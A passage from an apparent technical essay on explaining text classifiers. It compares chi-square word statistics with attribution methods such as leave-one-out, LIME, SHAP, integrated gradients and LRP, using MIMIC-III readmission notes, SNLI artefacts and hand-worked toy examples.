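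It is less clear why dictation is associated with not being readmitted. Perhaps surgeons dictated more often than other doctors, so that "job" marks surgical patients, as "postoperative" does. There is evidence that some surgical patients are less likely to die, though this doesn't show that they are less likely to be readmitted. In *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018) compared intensive care units in the same database, adjusting for severity of illness and other factors. They found that the odds of dying within 30 days were 70 percent lower in the cardiac surgery recovery unit than in the coronary care unit.

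A change of record system could also link "job" to the label, but it should do so in the opposite direction to the one observed. According to *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022), the hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, switched its clinical information system from CareVue to MetaVision in 2008. If dictation was more common before the switch, "job" would appear more often in summaries of older admissions. The database ends in 2012, so a patient from 2002 had ten years to come back and a patient from 2011 had about one. Older summaries should therefore be more likely to count as general readmissions, whereas "job" is associated with no readmission. It is also unclear whether the switch affected discharge summaries at all.

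*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* explains that its creators moved each patient's dates into the future by a random amount, so the true year of a note is hard to recover. Researchers can still tell which system a record came from. *Learning from a Biased Sample*, for example, used only the MetaVision data. Someone with access to the notes could calculate the score of "job" separately for each system. They could probably also find out what the word means in a few minutes by reading twenty of the summaries that contain it.

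### Directions to the car park

"Campus", "parking" and "garage" are associated with readmission, but they seem to come from directions to an appointment rather than from the description of the hospital stay. BIDMC's *Parking and Valet Services* page lists the hospital's garages under "East Campus" and "West Campus", so a single line of directions could contain all three words.

Discharge summaries are a natural place for such a line. Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, had physicians mark everything in 718 MIMIC-III summaries that called for action after the patient went home. They marked 4.59 percent of the 107,494 sentences as concerning appointments, about seven per summary. Neither source gives an example of a summary with parking directions, so this reading is also a conjecture.

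"Parking" occurs 135 times in the summaries of patients who returned, but presumably at most 19 times in those of the other group. It does not seem to be among that group's 2,000 most frequent words, which include "bipap" with only 19 mentions.

Patients who died in hospital needed no directions and could not return, which may be part of the reason but can't be the main one. If summaries lacked directions only because the patient had died, at least 86 percent of the second group would have to have died. Among the 27,477 intensive care patients that Waudby-Smith and colleagues studied, 11 percent died within 30 days.

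The definition of the label suggests a better explanation. MIMIC-III covers one hospital, so a patient who lives in another town and is later admitted to a hospital there counts as "not readmitted". Such a patient would probably also see a local doctor after discharge, and so would not need directions to a parking garage in Boston. "Parking" would then mark patients who get their regular care at this hospital and whose return the database could record. The word would predict the label well, but it would be of little use to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient will need care at any hospital again.

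For all four words, the chi-square score correctly identified a real difference between the groups, but the difference was hard to interpret. A reader looking for faults in the data would start with "parking", while one who expects medical insights may pass over it or find a medical meaning for it.

### Auditing a dataset

Counting words by label is an established way to look for artefacts, which are patterns that come from how people collected or labelled the data rather than from the task itself. The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence relates to another. If the first sentence is "a man is playing a guitar outside", then "a man is outdoors" follows from it (entailment), "a man is asleep" contradicts it (contradiction), and "a man is playing for his friends" could be true or false (neutral).

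To build a collection called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, then trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. Nobody can do the task properly without the captions, and always choosing the most common label would be right about 34 percent of the time. The classifier labeled 67 percent of the sentences correctly in SNLI and 53 percent in a later collection, MultiNLI.

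To find out how, Gururangan and colleagues scored each word by its pointwise mutual information with each label. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the expected count, so it uses the same two numbers as chi-square. For "food" and the negative reviews, with 140 observed and 80 expected, the score is ln 1.75, or 0.56. They added 100 to every count to keep rare words from filling the top of the list.

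Among the words most typical of contradictions were "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". The people who wrote the sentences probably chose "sleeping" because it contradicts almost any caption about an activity, and "cat" because it contradicts a caption about a dog. For entailment the list included general words such as "outdoors", "animal" and "instrument", which stay true if the caption mentions a park, a dog or a guitar. Most of these words are rare. "Sleeping" occurs in about 3 percent of the contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak signals. Neutral sentences also tended to be longer than entailed ones, which a list of words can't show.

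Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of search into a statistical test in *Competency Problems*. Suppose $n$ texts contain a certain word, a share $\hat p$ of them has a certain label, and the share would be $p_0$ if the word carried no information. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Of the 200 reviews containing "food", 140, or 70 percent, are negative, compared with 40 percent of the whole collection, so $z$ is 0.3/0.0346, or 8.66. Its square is 75, the same score that scikit-learn's function gives. With two classes, the square of $z$ always equals that score, but $z$ also has a sign, which shows whether the word's share of negative reviews is above or below that of the collection. In their own test, Gardner and colleagues expected every label equally often and used a stricter threshold to allow for the thousands of words they tested.

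If "job" occurs twice in each dictated summary, 126 of the 150 summaries with the word belong to patients who did not return, and $z$ is about 8.3. With 10,000 words tested, a threshold of roughly 4.9 keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 1 percent. The word would therefore have failed this audit by a wide margin, unless repeated admissions of the same patients account for much of the difference.

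Gardner and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should be informative about the label, because the rest of the text can always change that word's meaning. Every correlation between a word and a label would then be an artefact, including the one between "terrible" and negative film reviews.

Eisenstein (2022) disputes this in *Informativeness and Invariance*. He uses a toy grammar that generates reviews to show that a word can be correlated with the label even if changing the word would not change the label, and can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing the word would. In real language nearly every word will be correlated with the label to some extent, so the test cannot pick out the harmful cases without someone who knows the subject. For example, "bipap" and "parking" both lean strongly towards readmission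 in the readmission lists, and only knowledge of hospitals suggests that "bipap" reflects the patient's condition and "parking" reflects the paperwork.

### From artefact to shortcut

An artefact in the data becomes a shortcut only if the model uses it. To look for signs of this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test pairs into those the caption-free classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), then tested models that received both sentences. DIIN, one of the best at the time, classified 93.4 percent of the easy pairs correctly but only 72.7 percent of the hard ones.

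The gap suggests that the model relied on the artefacts, though the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. Gardner and colleagues tested this more directly by giving fine-tuned models a single word and otherwise empty input. The models tended towards the label that the word's statistic favoured. This is a tendency across many words, so it doesn't establish that a model uses any particular one.

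There is no comparable evidence for the readmission network. This matters because the model may not work in another hospital, or in the same hospital a few years later. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) tested other models on MIMIC-III using the true year of care, which is not public. When the models used raw features to predict deaths in intensive care, their AUC fell by as much as 0.29 over the years. Grouping related features into broader clinical categories reduced the largest loss to 0.06. These were not text classifiers, but the wording and layout of notes can change just as easily as the names of measurements.

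A hospital can act without knowing whether the network uses "job". It can delete the footer and the directions from all summaries, retrain the network and compare its accuracy before and after. A large drop would suggest that the deleted text mattered. Otherwise, the hospital has lost little or no accuracy by removing it.

Anyone using chi-square to audit a dataset should calculate it on all the labelled texts, before training. Restricting the audit to texts that one network classified correctly makes rare artefacts harder to find and leaves out any errors they caused. The list for general readmission covers less than 8 percent of the summaries in that dataset.

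### Useful to the model but unrelated to the label

The words discussed so far go with the label, and the model may or may not use them. The reverse case, in which the model uses a word that is unrelated to the label, has caused a longer dispute. Suppose a hospital has a long form and a short form for its summaries. The long form includes a four-line checklist, and each line contains the words "checklist" and "tablet". Outside the checklist, "tablet" appears twice in the summary of every patient who returned and never in the other summaries. The four combinations of form and outcome are equally common.

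| Summary | "tablet" | "checklist" | "tablet" minus "checklist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, short form | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Returned, long form | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Did not return, short form | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did not return, long form | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The number of mentions of "tablet" depends partly on the form, so no single cut-off gets more than three of the four kinds of summary right. A model that subtracts the number of mentions of "checklist" gets all four right, even though "checklist" occurs in half the summaries of each class and therefore has a chi-square score of zero. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor because it helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. A convolutional network with max pooling doesn't count words, so it couldn't make this subtraction, but the random forest in the readmission study received word frequencies and could have made an equivalent distinction.

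This model's weights are 1 for "tablet" and −1 for "checklist". In *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned against reading such weights as signs of importance. Brain researchers train models on measurements from many points on the head to predict, for example, what a person is looking at. A sensor that picks up only noise can get a large weight because the model uses it to remove noise from another sensor's signal. A researcher who takes the large weight as a sign of importance may then conclude that the wrong part of the brain is involved.

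Their remedy for a linear model is to calculate how each feature varies together with the model's output $\hat y$:

$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

In the example, the output is 2 for patients who returned and 0 for the others, so its variance is 1. Its covariance is 1 with "tablet" and 0 with "checklist". Dividing these covariances by the variance gives what Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern, which is 1 for "tablet" and 0 for the suppressor, "checklist". Chi-square scores for predicted labels are a rough counterpart for word counts, since they also measure association with the output. They would also give "checklist" a score of zero.

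In *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) propose as a minimum condition that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the true label. They tested a range of explanation methods, including SHAP, on artificial data they had created, so they knew which features met this condition and which were suppressors. Most of the methods could not distinguish between the two.

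A word that reaches the top of a chi-square list because of a genuine association meets this condition automatically. By this standard, the method does better than many that examine the model, at least in avoiding false positives. But the standard also rules out "not" in the 100 toy reviews, because the word occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews and so has no association with the label by itself. If "not" were removed, the network would misclassify every review that had contained it. Most readers would find an explanation of "it was not good" absurd if it left out "not".

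If a rule counts "not" as associated with the label because it is informative in combination with "good" or "bad", it must also count the suppressor, "checklist", which is informative in combination with "tablet". Four mentions of "tablet" would be a sign that the patient returned if there were no checklist, but with a checklist they are a sign that the patient did not.

### What the explanation is for

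Chen, Janizek and colleagues described a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, which applies here too. In their example, body mass index is related to the outcome, but the model doesn't use it. "Checklist" is the opposite case, because the model uses it although it is unrelated to the outcome. A method that is true to the model should include "checklist" and leave out body mass index, and a method that is true to the data may do the reverse.

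Which of these is preferable depends on what someone intends to do with the answer. A medical researcher who wants to know what distinguishes patients who return has no use for "checklist" and would be misled by an explanation that highlights it. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know about it. Suppose the hospital rewrites the form so that the checklist lines no longer contain "tablet". The long-form summaries of patients who returned now mention "tablet" twice and "checklist" four times, for a difference of −2, and the model wrongly predicts that these patients will not return. The engineer could not have foreseen this error from a chi-square list of the old summaries.

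Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) accept that people ask different questions. In *Explainable AI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness*, they object that most explanation methods are developed without specifying which question they are meant to answer, so nobody can determine whether the answer is correct. They want researchers to define the problem before designing the method. They also argue that highlighting features unrelated to the label makes a method less useful for checking models and data. That is convincing if the user takes every highlighted word as evidence about the outcome, but less so for the engineer, who would learn more from the suppressor than from "tablet".

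More recent work has extended the remedy to other models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) approximates a complex model near a single input with a linear one, then converts the linear model's weights into a pattern. On artificial images whose informative pixels were known, this reduced the importance given to suppressors. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* (Clark and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar correction for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. A suppressor can have a pronounced curve in these models too, although people often regard them as readable without further help.

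These corrections do not settle which kind of explanation a user should get. Sarpong and Commey (2026) concluded that every attribution method rests on assumptions about what a contribution is, and this applies to patterns as much as to weights. If the clinician whom Shanklin and colleagues describe used the model with the two forms, a pattern would show only "tablet", a plausible medical word. It would not show that the prediction also depends on which form a colleague filled in.

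## How do methods that examine the network itself score words?

To find out whether a network uses the word "checklist", an engineer has to examine the network. The engineer can either change the text and compare the predictions, which only requires being able to run the network, or trace the calculation through the network's filters and weights.

The toy network for "the food was not good" is small enough to try the main methods by hand. Filter A responds to "good" with 3 and to "food" with 1, and filter B responds to "not good" with 3. The positive score is A − B and the negative score is B. The probability depends only on the difference between these two scores, which I will call the complaint score:

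$$\text{negative score}-\text{positive score}=2B-A.$$

If the complaint score is above zero, the network predicts "negative". For the full sentence it is 6 − 3 = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. "The" and "was" don't affect it, so only "food", "not" and "good" need scores.

### Leaving a word out

The simplest method deletes one word and runs the network again. Without "not", the complaint score falls from 3 to −3, so "not" scores 6. Without "good", filter B no longer responds and filter A keeps "food" instead, so the complaint score falls to −1 and "good" scores 4. Deleting "food" doesn't change the complaint score, so "food" scores 0.

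Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, averaged such changes over all the test texts that contain a word. If $P(e)$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label of text $e$, and $S(e)=-\ln P(e)$, then the importance of word $w$ is

$$I(w)=\frac{1}{|E_w|}\sum_{e\in E_w}\frac{S_{\neg w}(e)-S(e)}{S(e)},$$

where $E_w$ is the set of texts with the word and $S_{\neg w}$ is the value after deleting it. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their tables follow this one.) In the toy sentence, "not" gets about 62 and "good" about 26. The numbers are so large because $S$ is only 0.05 when the network is this confident, so a few confident predictions can dominate a word's average.

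Li and colleagues compared three recurrent networks on the same sentences from film reviews. The most accurate network depended most on "masterpiece" (with a score of 104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). The least accurate depended most on "pathetic" (8.3), "dreadful" (6.2) and "brilliant" (5.6). "Disaster" scored 3.7 in the most accurate network and 0.02 in the least accurate. A chi-square list for these sentences would be the same for every network.

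The scores can also be negative. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", for example, the best network gave the true label a higher probability without "bonehead". Words like this help explain errors.

Deleting one word at a time fails when a text repeats itself. In "the food was not good, not good", deleting any one word leaves one "not good" intact, so the complaint score stays at 3 and every word scores zero. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a related problem, which is that networks can remain confident about texts too short for people to understand. This may show up only after several deletions.

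### A simple model of many altered copies

LIME deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain, usually with a limit on how many words it may use.

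For text, the simple model $g$ is linear, meaning that it adds up one number for each remaining word. LIME chooses these numbers to make

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for copy $z$ and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of that copy. ELI5's *TextExplainer*, the documentation of a tool that includes LIME, stresses that the simple model learns to predict the classifier's output and not the true labels.

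Suppose we always keep "the food was" and remove only the other two words:

| Copy | Complaint score |
|---|---|
| the food was not good | 3 |
| the food was good | −3 |
| the food was not | −1 |
| the food was | −1 |

If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear model gives "not" 3 and "good" 1, with a constant of −2.5. If each remaining word doubles a copy's weight, "not" gets 4 and "good" gets 2. The scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 6 and 4 as the weights increasingly favour the closest copies. LIME's results therefore depend on someone's choice of what counts as close.

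The linear model also can't capture that "good" has the opposite effect after "not". With equal weights, it predicts a complaint score of 1.5 for the original sentence, but the true value is 3.

ELI5 reports how well the simple model matches the classifier on further altered copies, but this check does not catch every failure. One test classifier used the word "medication" and whether the text had an odd number of characters. LIME found only the word, and the match of 79 percent was low enough to raise suspicion. Another classifier used strings of four or five characters, yet LIME's explanation in terms of whole words matched it 92 percent of the time. The copies are also random, so a second run can give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

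Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Multimodal Risk Assessment Model for Surgical Site Infection (AMRAMS)* to explain a hospital model that has the same basic design as Kim's and predicts infections after surgery from notes and laboratory values. They made 10,000 altered copies of each note they explained. "Malignant tumor" raised the predicted risk and "laparoscope" lowered it. They showed scores for only three notes, so the results don't establish which words matter to the model in general.

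### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, can also be calculated for the words of a text. The method adds the words one at a time and averages each word's effect over all possible orders.

We start again with "the food was", which has a complaint score of −1. If "not" comes first, it changes nothing, and "good" then raises the score by 4. If "good" comes first, it lowers the score by 2, and "not" then raises it by 6. The averages are

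$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\frac{0+6}{2}=3,\qquad \phi_{\text{good}}=\frac{4-2}{2}=1.$$

They add up to 4, exactly the difference between −1 and the full sentence's 3. For a text with $M$ words, the general formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all selections of the other words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP to estimate these values. They proved that no other way of adding up word scores meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, and absent words must score zero. If a change to the model increases a word's effect or leaves it the same, whatever the other words are, the word's score must not fall.

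The number of selections doubles with each added word, so a text of 20 words has more than a million. One version, Kernel SHAP, therefore applies LIME's procedure to a sample of the selections, with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula.

If "food" may be removed too, there are six possible orders, and the values are 3 for "not", 0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "food". LIME with equal weights happens to give the same three numbers. "Food" gets a score even though max pooling discards it in the full sentence, because in half of the orders it comes before "good", and filter A keeps it until "good" is added.

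Lundberg and Lee asked people about a similar case. Three men together earn money based on the highest score any of them gets in a quiz. They answer five, four and no questions correctly, so they earn $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the second man would have earned $4 without the first. The way people divided the money matched SHAP much more closely than it matched the other methods. This agreement makes the scores plausible, but someone who wants to know which words influenced this prediction may still object to a score for "food".

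Representing a missing word is also difficult. SHAP often assumes the words are independent, so it can test combinations that would never occur in a real text.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input number changes very slightly. In the toy sentence, raising the second number in the vector for "not" raises the complaint score by twice as much, so the gradient is 2. Raising the first number in the vector for "good" adds twice the change through filter B and subtracts it once through filter A, so the gradient is 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input number gives 6 for "not" and 3 for "good". These add up to 9, three times the complaint score.

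The gradient can also be zero for an important input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ and averages the gradients along a straight line to the actual input $x$:

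$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For text, they recommend a baseline in which every word vector is zero. In the toy network, all the vectors then increase together from zero to full strength. Filter B begins to respond at half strength. Until then, the gradient is 0 for "not" and −1 for "good". Afterwards, it is 2 for "not" and 1 for "good". The averages are 1 and 0, and multiplying them by 3 gives 3 for "not" and 0 for "good". "Food" also gets 0, because filter A responds more strongly to "good" throughout.

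These scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, here 3 − 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough, and recommend checking that the scores add up to this difference. They also tried the method on a network of Kim's design that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. The network relied on sensible phrases such as "how many", but also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

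The weakness is the baseline, because the scores partly depend on how the network responds to a sentence that no one could write, one with half-strength word vectors.

### Passing the score back

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for images. The basic rule is

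$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{i}z_{ik}}\,R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the share that has reached unit $k$, and $z_{jk}$ is the amount that unit $j$ in the layer before contributed to it.

In the toy network, the complaint score of 3 is the sum of 6 from filter B and −3 from filter A. Each filter passes its whole share back to the n-gram that max pooling kept. "Good" therefore receives −3 from filter A. "Not" and "good" contributed equally to filter B, so each receives 3 from it. The totals are 3 for "not" and 0 for "good".

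A zero for "good" is misleading because the word has two strong effects that cancel out. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, stop one step earlier and score the n-grams. In the toy network, this would give "not good" 6 and "good" −3, which describes the network much better. One of their own networks classified "Not bad and very comprehensible" as negative because it relied on "not" whatever followed it, and the method helped to explain this result.

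They also found that the basic rule can reverse the signs of the contributions. Suppose four units contribute −3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of −1. Dividing by the total gives 3, −2, −1 and 1, so the unit that lowers the result most appears to support it most. Multiplying by the amount being passed back corrects the signs if that amount is the total itself, but not if it is a probability, which is never negative. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze avoid this problem by dividing by the sum of the absolute values.

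LRP can also give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. Suppose we add 2 to every response of filter A and compensate by adding 2 to the final complaint score. For any sentence made of these five words, the result is unchanged. But if LRP divides the added constant equally between the two filters, a common convention, "not" gets 3.5 and "good" gets −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious fault because chance in training can decide which of two such networks we get. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP does not have this problem.

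### Two models with the same accuracy

*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) used LRP to compare convolutional networks with a support vector machine (SVM). The models sorted posts from 20 online discussion groups by topic, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. The SVM received TF-IDF values for 70,631 words. The networks had one layer of filters and used word vectors trained on other texts.

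| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SVM | 80.10% |
| Network, one-word filters | 79.79% |
| Network, two-word filters | 80.19% |
| Network, three-word filters | 79.75% |

To find the typical words of a topic, Arras and colleagues calculated scores for that topic in every test post, whatever its true or predicted label, and listed the highest-scoring words. In their 2016 preprint, the top words for space in the network with two-word filters included "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", and those for medicine included "symptoms" and "treatments". Some of the network's top words had never occurred in the training posts, and the SVM had to ignore such words. The network also gave a high score to "weightlessness" in a post about space, although that word was not in the training posts either, because its vector resembled those of words that were.

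The SVM's list for space included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Henry" occurred 201 times in the training posts, and 79.1 percent of those occurrences were in the space group, presumably because of a frequent contributor. Its chi-square score for space, computed from token counts, would be about 2,300, so a chi-square list might well include it for either model. The SVM's list for medicine included "she", which occurred 18 times in a single post.

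Arras and colleagues then tested the scores by deleting up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. They compared LRP with squared gradients and random deletion. In posts that the networks had classified correctly, deleting the words with the highest LRP scores reduced accuracy the most. In misclassified posts, accuracy rose when they deleted either the words that counted most against the true topic or those that counted most in favour of the wrong one, and LRP again had the largest effect. Squared gradients were of little use for finding words that count against a topic, because they are never negative.

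Arras and colleagues also tried to measure how well each model can be explained. They summarised every post as a combination of its words, weighted by their LRP scores, then predicted the topic of half the summaries from the most similar summaries in the other half. The predictions were correct 80.76 percent of the time with the two-word network's scores and 79.78 percent with the SVM's. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is easier to explain, even though the models are about equally accurate.

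The difference is less than one percentage point and was significant only at the 10 percent level. The test also favours scores that highlight words typical of a topic, which does not make those scores faithful to the model. An SVM of this kind is a linear model, so its scores are its weights multiplied by the word values, plus a small constant. If "she" has a high score, the SVM used "she". The highlighted words may look odd because the SVM itself relies on odd words. The study does establish that two models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on quite different words.

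### From single texts to one list

All of these scores apply to a single text. The fair counterpart of a chi-square list combines the scores from many texts. The simplest way is to add up the scores of a word wherever it occurs:

$$G(w)=\sum_{\text{texts}}\;\sum_{\text{occurrences of }w}\phi.$$

Suppose 60 positive reviews read "the food was good" and 40 negative ones read "the food was not good". The toy network classifies them all correctly. In the positive reviews, the Shapley values are −2.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "food". In the negative ones, they are 3 for "not", 0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "food". The total for "good" is therefore 60 · (−2.5) + 40 · 0.5 = −130.

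A second model has a single filter that detects "not". Its complaint score is 3 if the word is present and −3 if it isn't, so it gives the same probabilities as the first model for all 100 reviews.

| Word | Chi-square, either model | Summed Shapley values, toy network | Summed Shapley values, "not" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 100 | 120 | 240 |
| good | 0 | −130 | 0 |
| food | 0 | −50 | 0 |

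"Good" occurs in every review, so its chi-square score is zero, but the toy network depends on it heavily. Chi-square scores for the predicted labels would be the same too, so we can only tell the two models apart by testing them on altered texts or looking inside them. The signs of the sums also show that "good" counts against a complaint and "not" counts towards one.

Researchers combine the scores in different ways, which affects the list. Sums favour common words, as chi-square does. Li and colleagues used averages, which give rare words a better chance of ranking highly. Arras and colleagues ranked words by their highest single score, so one unusual post can put a word on the list. Ribeiro and colleagues added up the absolute values, which loses the sign, and took the square root. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) combines LIME's results into a separate list for each class.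 People in the study strongly preferred these lists to other measures of importance, though that is evidence only of plausibility.

Liu and colleagues could have made such a list from all 708 test summaries for general readmission, including the errors. The table below shows the scores for the toy sentence and roughly how much work the list would take if each summary had 1,000 words.

| Method | "not" | "good" | "food" | Runs for 708 summaries | Access needed |
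|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a word out | 6 | 4 | 0 | 709,000 | Outputs |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 million | Outputs |
| SHAP | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Depends on the sample | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 70,800, forwards and back | Gradients |
| LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 708, forwards and back | Weights and all responses |

Chi-square needs only the 708 predictions, the true labels and some counting. Running a small convolutional network millions of times is feasible, but this is harder with a large model. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) points out that, in principle, a global list requires the full calculation for every word of every document.

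### Scores for current language models

Researchers still use these methods on transformers. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP is computationally demanding on long texts, which limits its use at scale. Models that write text raise another problem, because each new word depends on both the prompt and the words the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence of the prompt through those intermediate words. On two sets of questions, this improved the results of five attribution methods for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models in all 40 comparisons, by 11 percent on average. The tests altered parts of the input and measured how the output changed.

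Larger models still have the older weaknesses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful score. The score must predict the effect of changing the text, and the model must have encountered that kind of change in training. Gradients fail the first condition because the effect of a tiny change in a word vector is a poor guide to the effect of deleting the word. Methods that delete or mask words fail the second unless the model was trained on texts with missing words. A developer can include such texts when training a new model, but this doesn't help someone explaining a finished one.

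Even the sign of a score, an apparent advantage over chi-square, may be unreliable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 and 0.28 for two kinds of classifier) but did not reliably predict its direction. For the simpler, linear classifier, the weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. The study tested internal features rather than words, so word scores may do better or worse.

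## Do different methods pick the same words?

A direct test of the chi-square list would mean calculating both chi-square scores and attributions on the texts that one trained network classified correctly, then comparing the two lists of words. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, and Liu and colleagues did not make one for the readmission network. The closest studies compare a similar word statistic with a network's filters, or compare important words across several models.

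### A word statistic and a network's filters

In *Text Deconvolution Saliency (TDS)*, Vanni, Ducoffe and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks with three-word filters on English film reviews, speeches by French presidents and texts by 22 Latin authors. They also calculated a z-score for every word, roughly the square root of a chi-square score with a sign added.

The z-scores alone make a reasonable classifier. Vanni and colleagues added up the scores of a passage's words for each class and chose the class with the highest total.

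| Texts | Accuracy of summed z-scores | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 97% |
| French | 89% | 91% |
| Latin | 84% | 93% |

Vanni and colleagues used deconvolution, which projects the filters' responses back onto the words, to find out which words the network responded to. In a passage by the Roman historian Livy, "castra" (camp) had both a high z-score and a high deconvolution score. The words "et" and "que", which both mean "and", also had high z-scores but affected the network much less. The correlation between the two measures was 0.38. Vanni and colleagues interpret this as no linear relationship, although over some 50 words it is better described as a weak one. They also say that this passage is one of those where the two measures correlate most closely in their data.

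One film reviewer wrote that they enjoyed only three moments of a film and that the person in the next seat fell asleep. The z-scores classified this review as positive, mainly because "and" scored 12.23 for positive reviews. The network correctly classified it as negative, apparently because its filters responded to phrases. "Asleep" is only slightly typical of negative reviews (1.13), but "fall" and "asleep" together are highly typical of them.

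These examples may exaggerate the disagreement, because Vanni and colleagues showed only passages that the z-scores misclassified and the network classified correctly. Their measure also leaves out the network's final layers, so it shows what the filters respond to but not which class a word supports. *From text saliency to linguistic objects* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the measure cannot show how the network uses a word, and introduces a new measure that includes the final layers and gives a score for each class.

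Du and colleagues also looked beyond the most important word in each prediction. In their sentence-pair task, that word was near the top of their ranking by word counts in 25.3 percent of the examples. At least one of the two most important words was near the top in 51.3 percent, and at least one of the three most important in 66.0 percent. So when the first word was not near the top, the second was in about 35 percent of cases. If the classifier relied most on the words most closely tied to the labels, the first word should have been near the top more often than the second. The fact-checking task shows the same pattern.

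Du and colleagues traced the attributions back only as far as BERT's output, where each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours. Some of the credit assigned to a word may therefore belong to other words.

### Four models and one restaurant review

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared models and methods more systematically, but did not include a convolutional network. Its main models were a linear SVM, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), a recurrent network with attention, and BERT. With attention, a network calculates how much weight to give each word when it combines them. The models classified Yelp reviews and sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and hotel reviews as genuine or fake.

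For each test text, Lai and colleagues listed the most important words according to LIME, SHAP and a measure built into each model, such as the SVM's weights or a network's attention. They measured the overlap between two lists $A$ and $B$ by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two lists of ten words with five in common have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

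For one review of a burrito restaurant, they printed the top ten words from the built-in measures and from LIME. The lists have this many words in common:

| Models compared | Built-in measures | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 7 |
| SVM and recurrent network | 5 | 6 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 3 |

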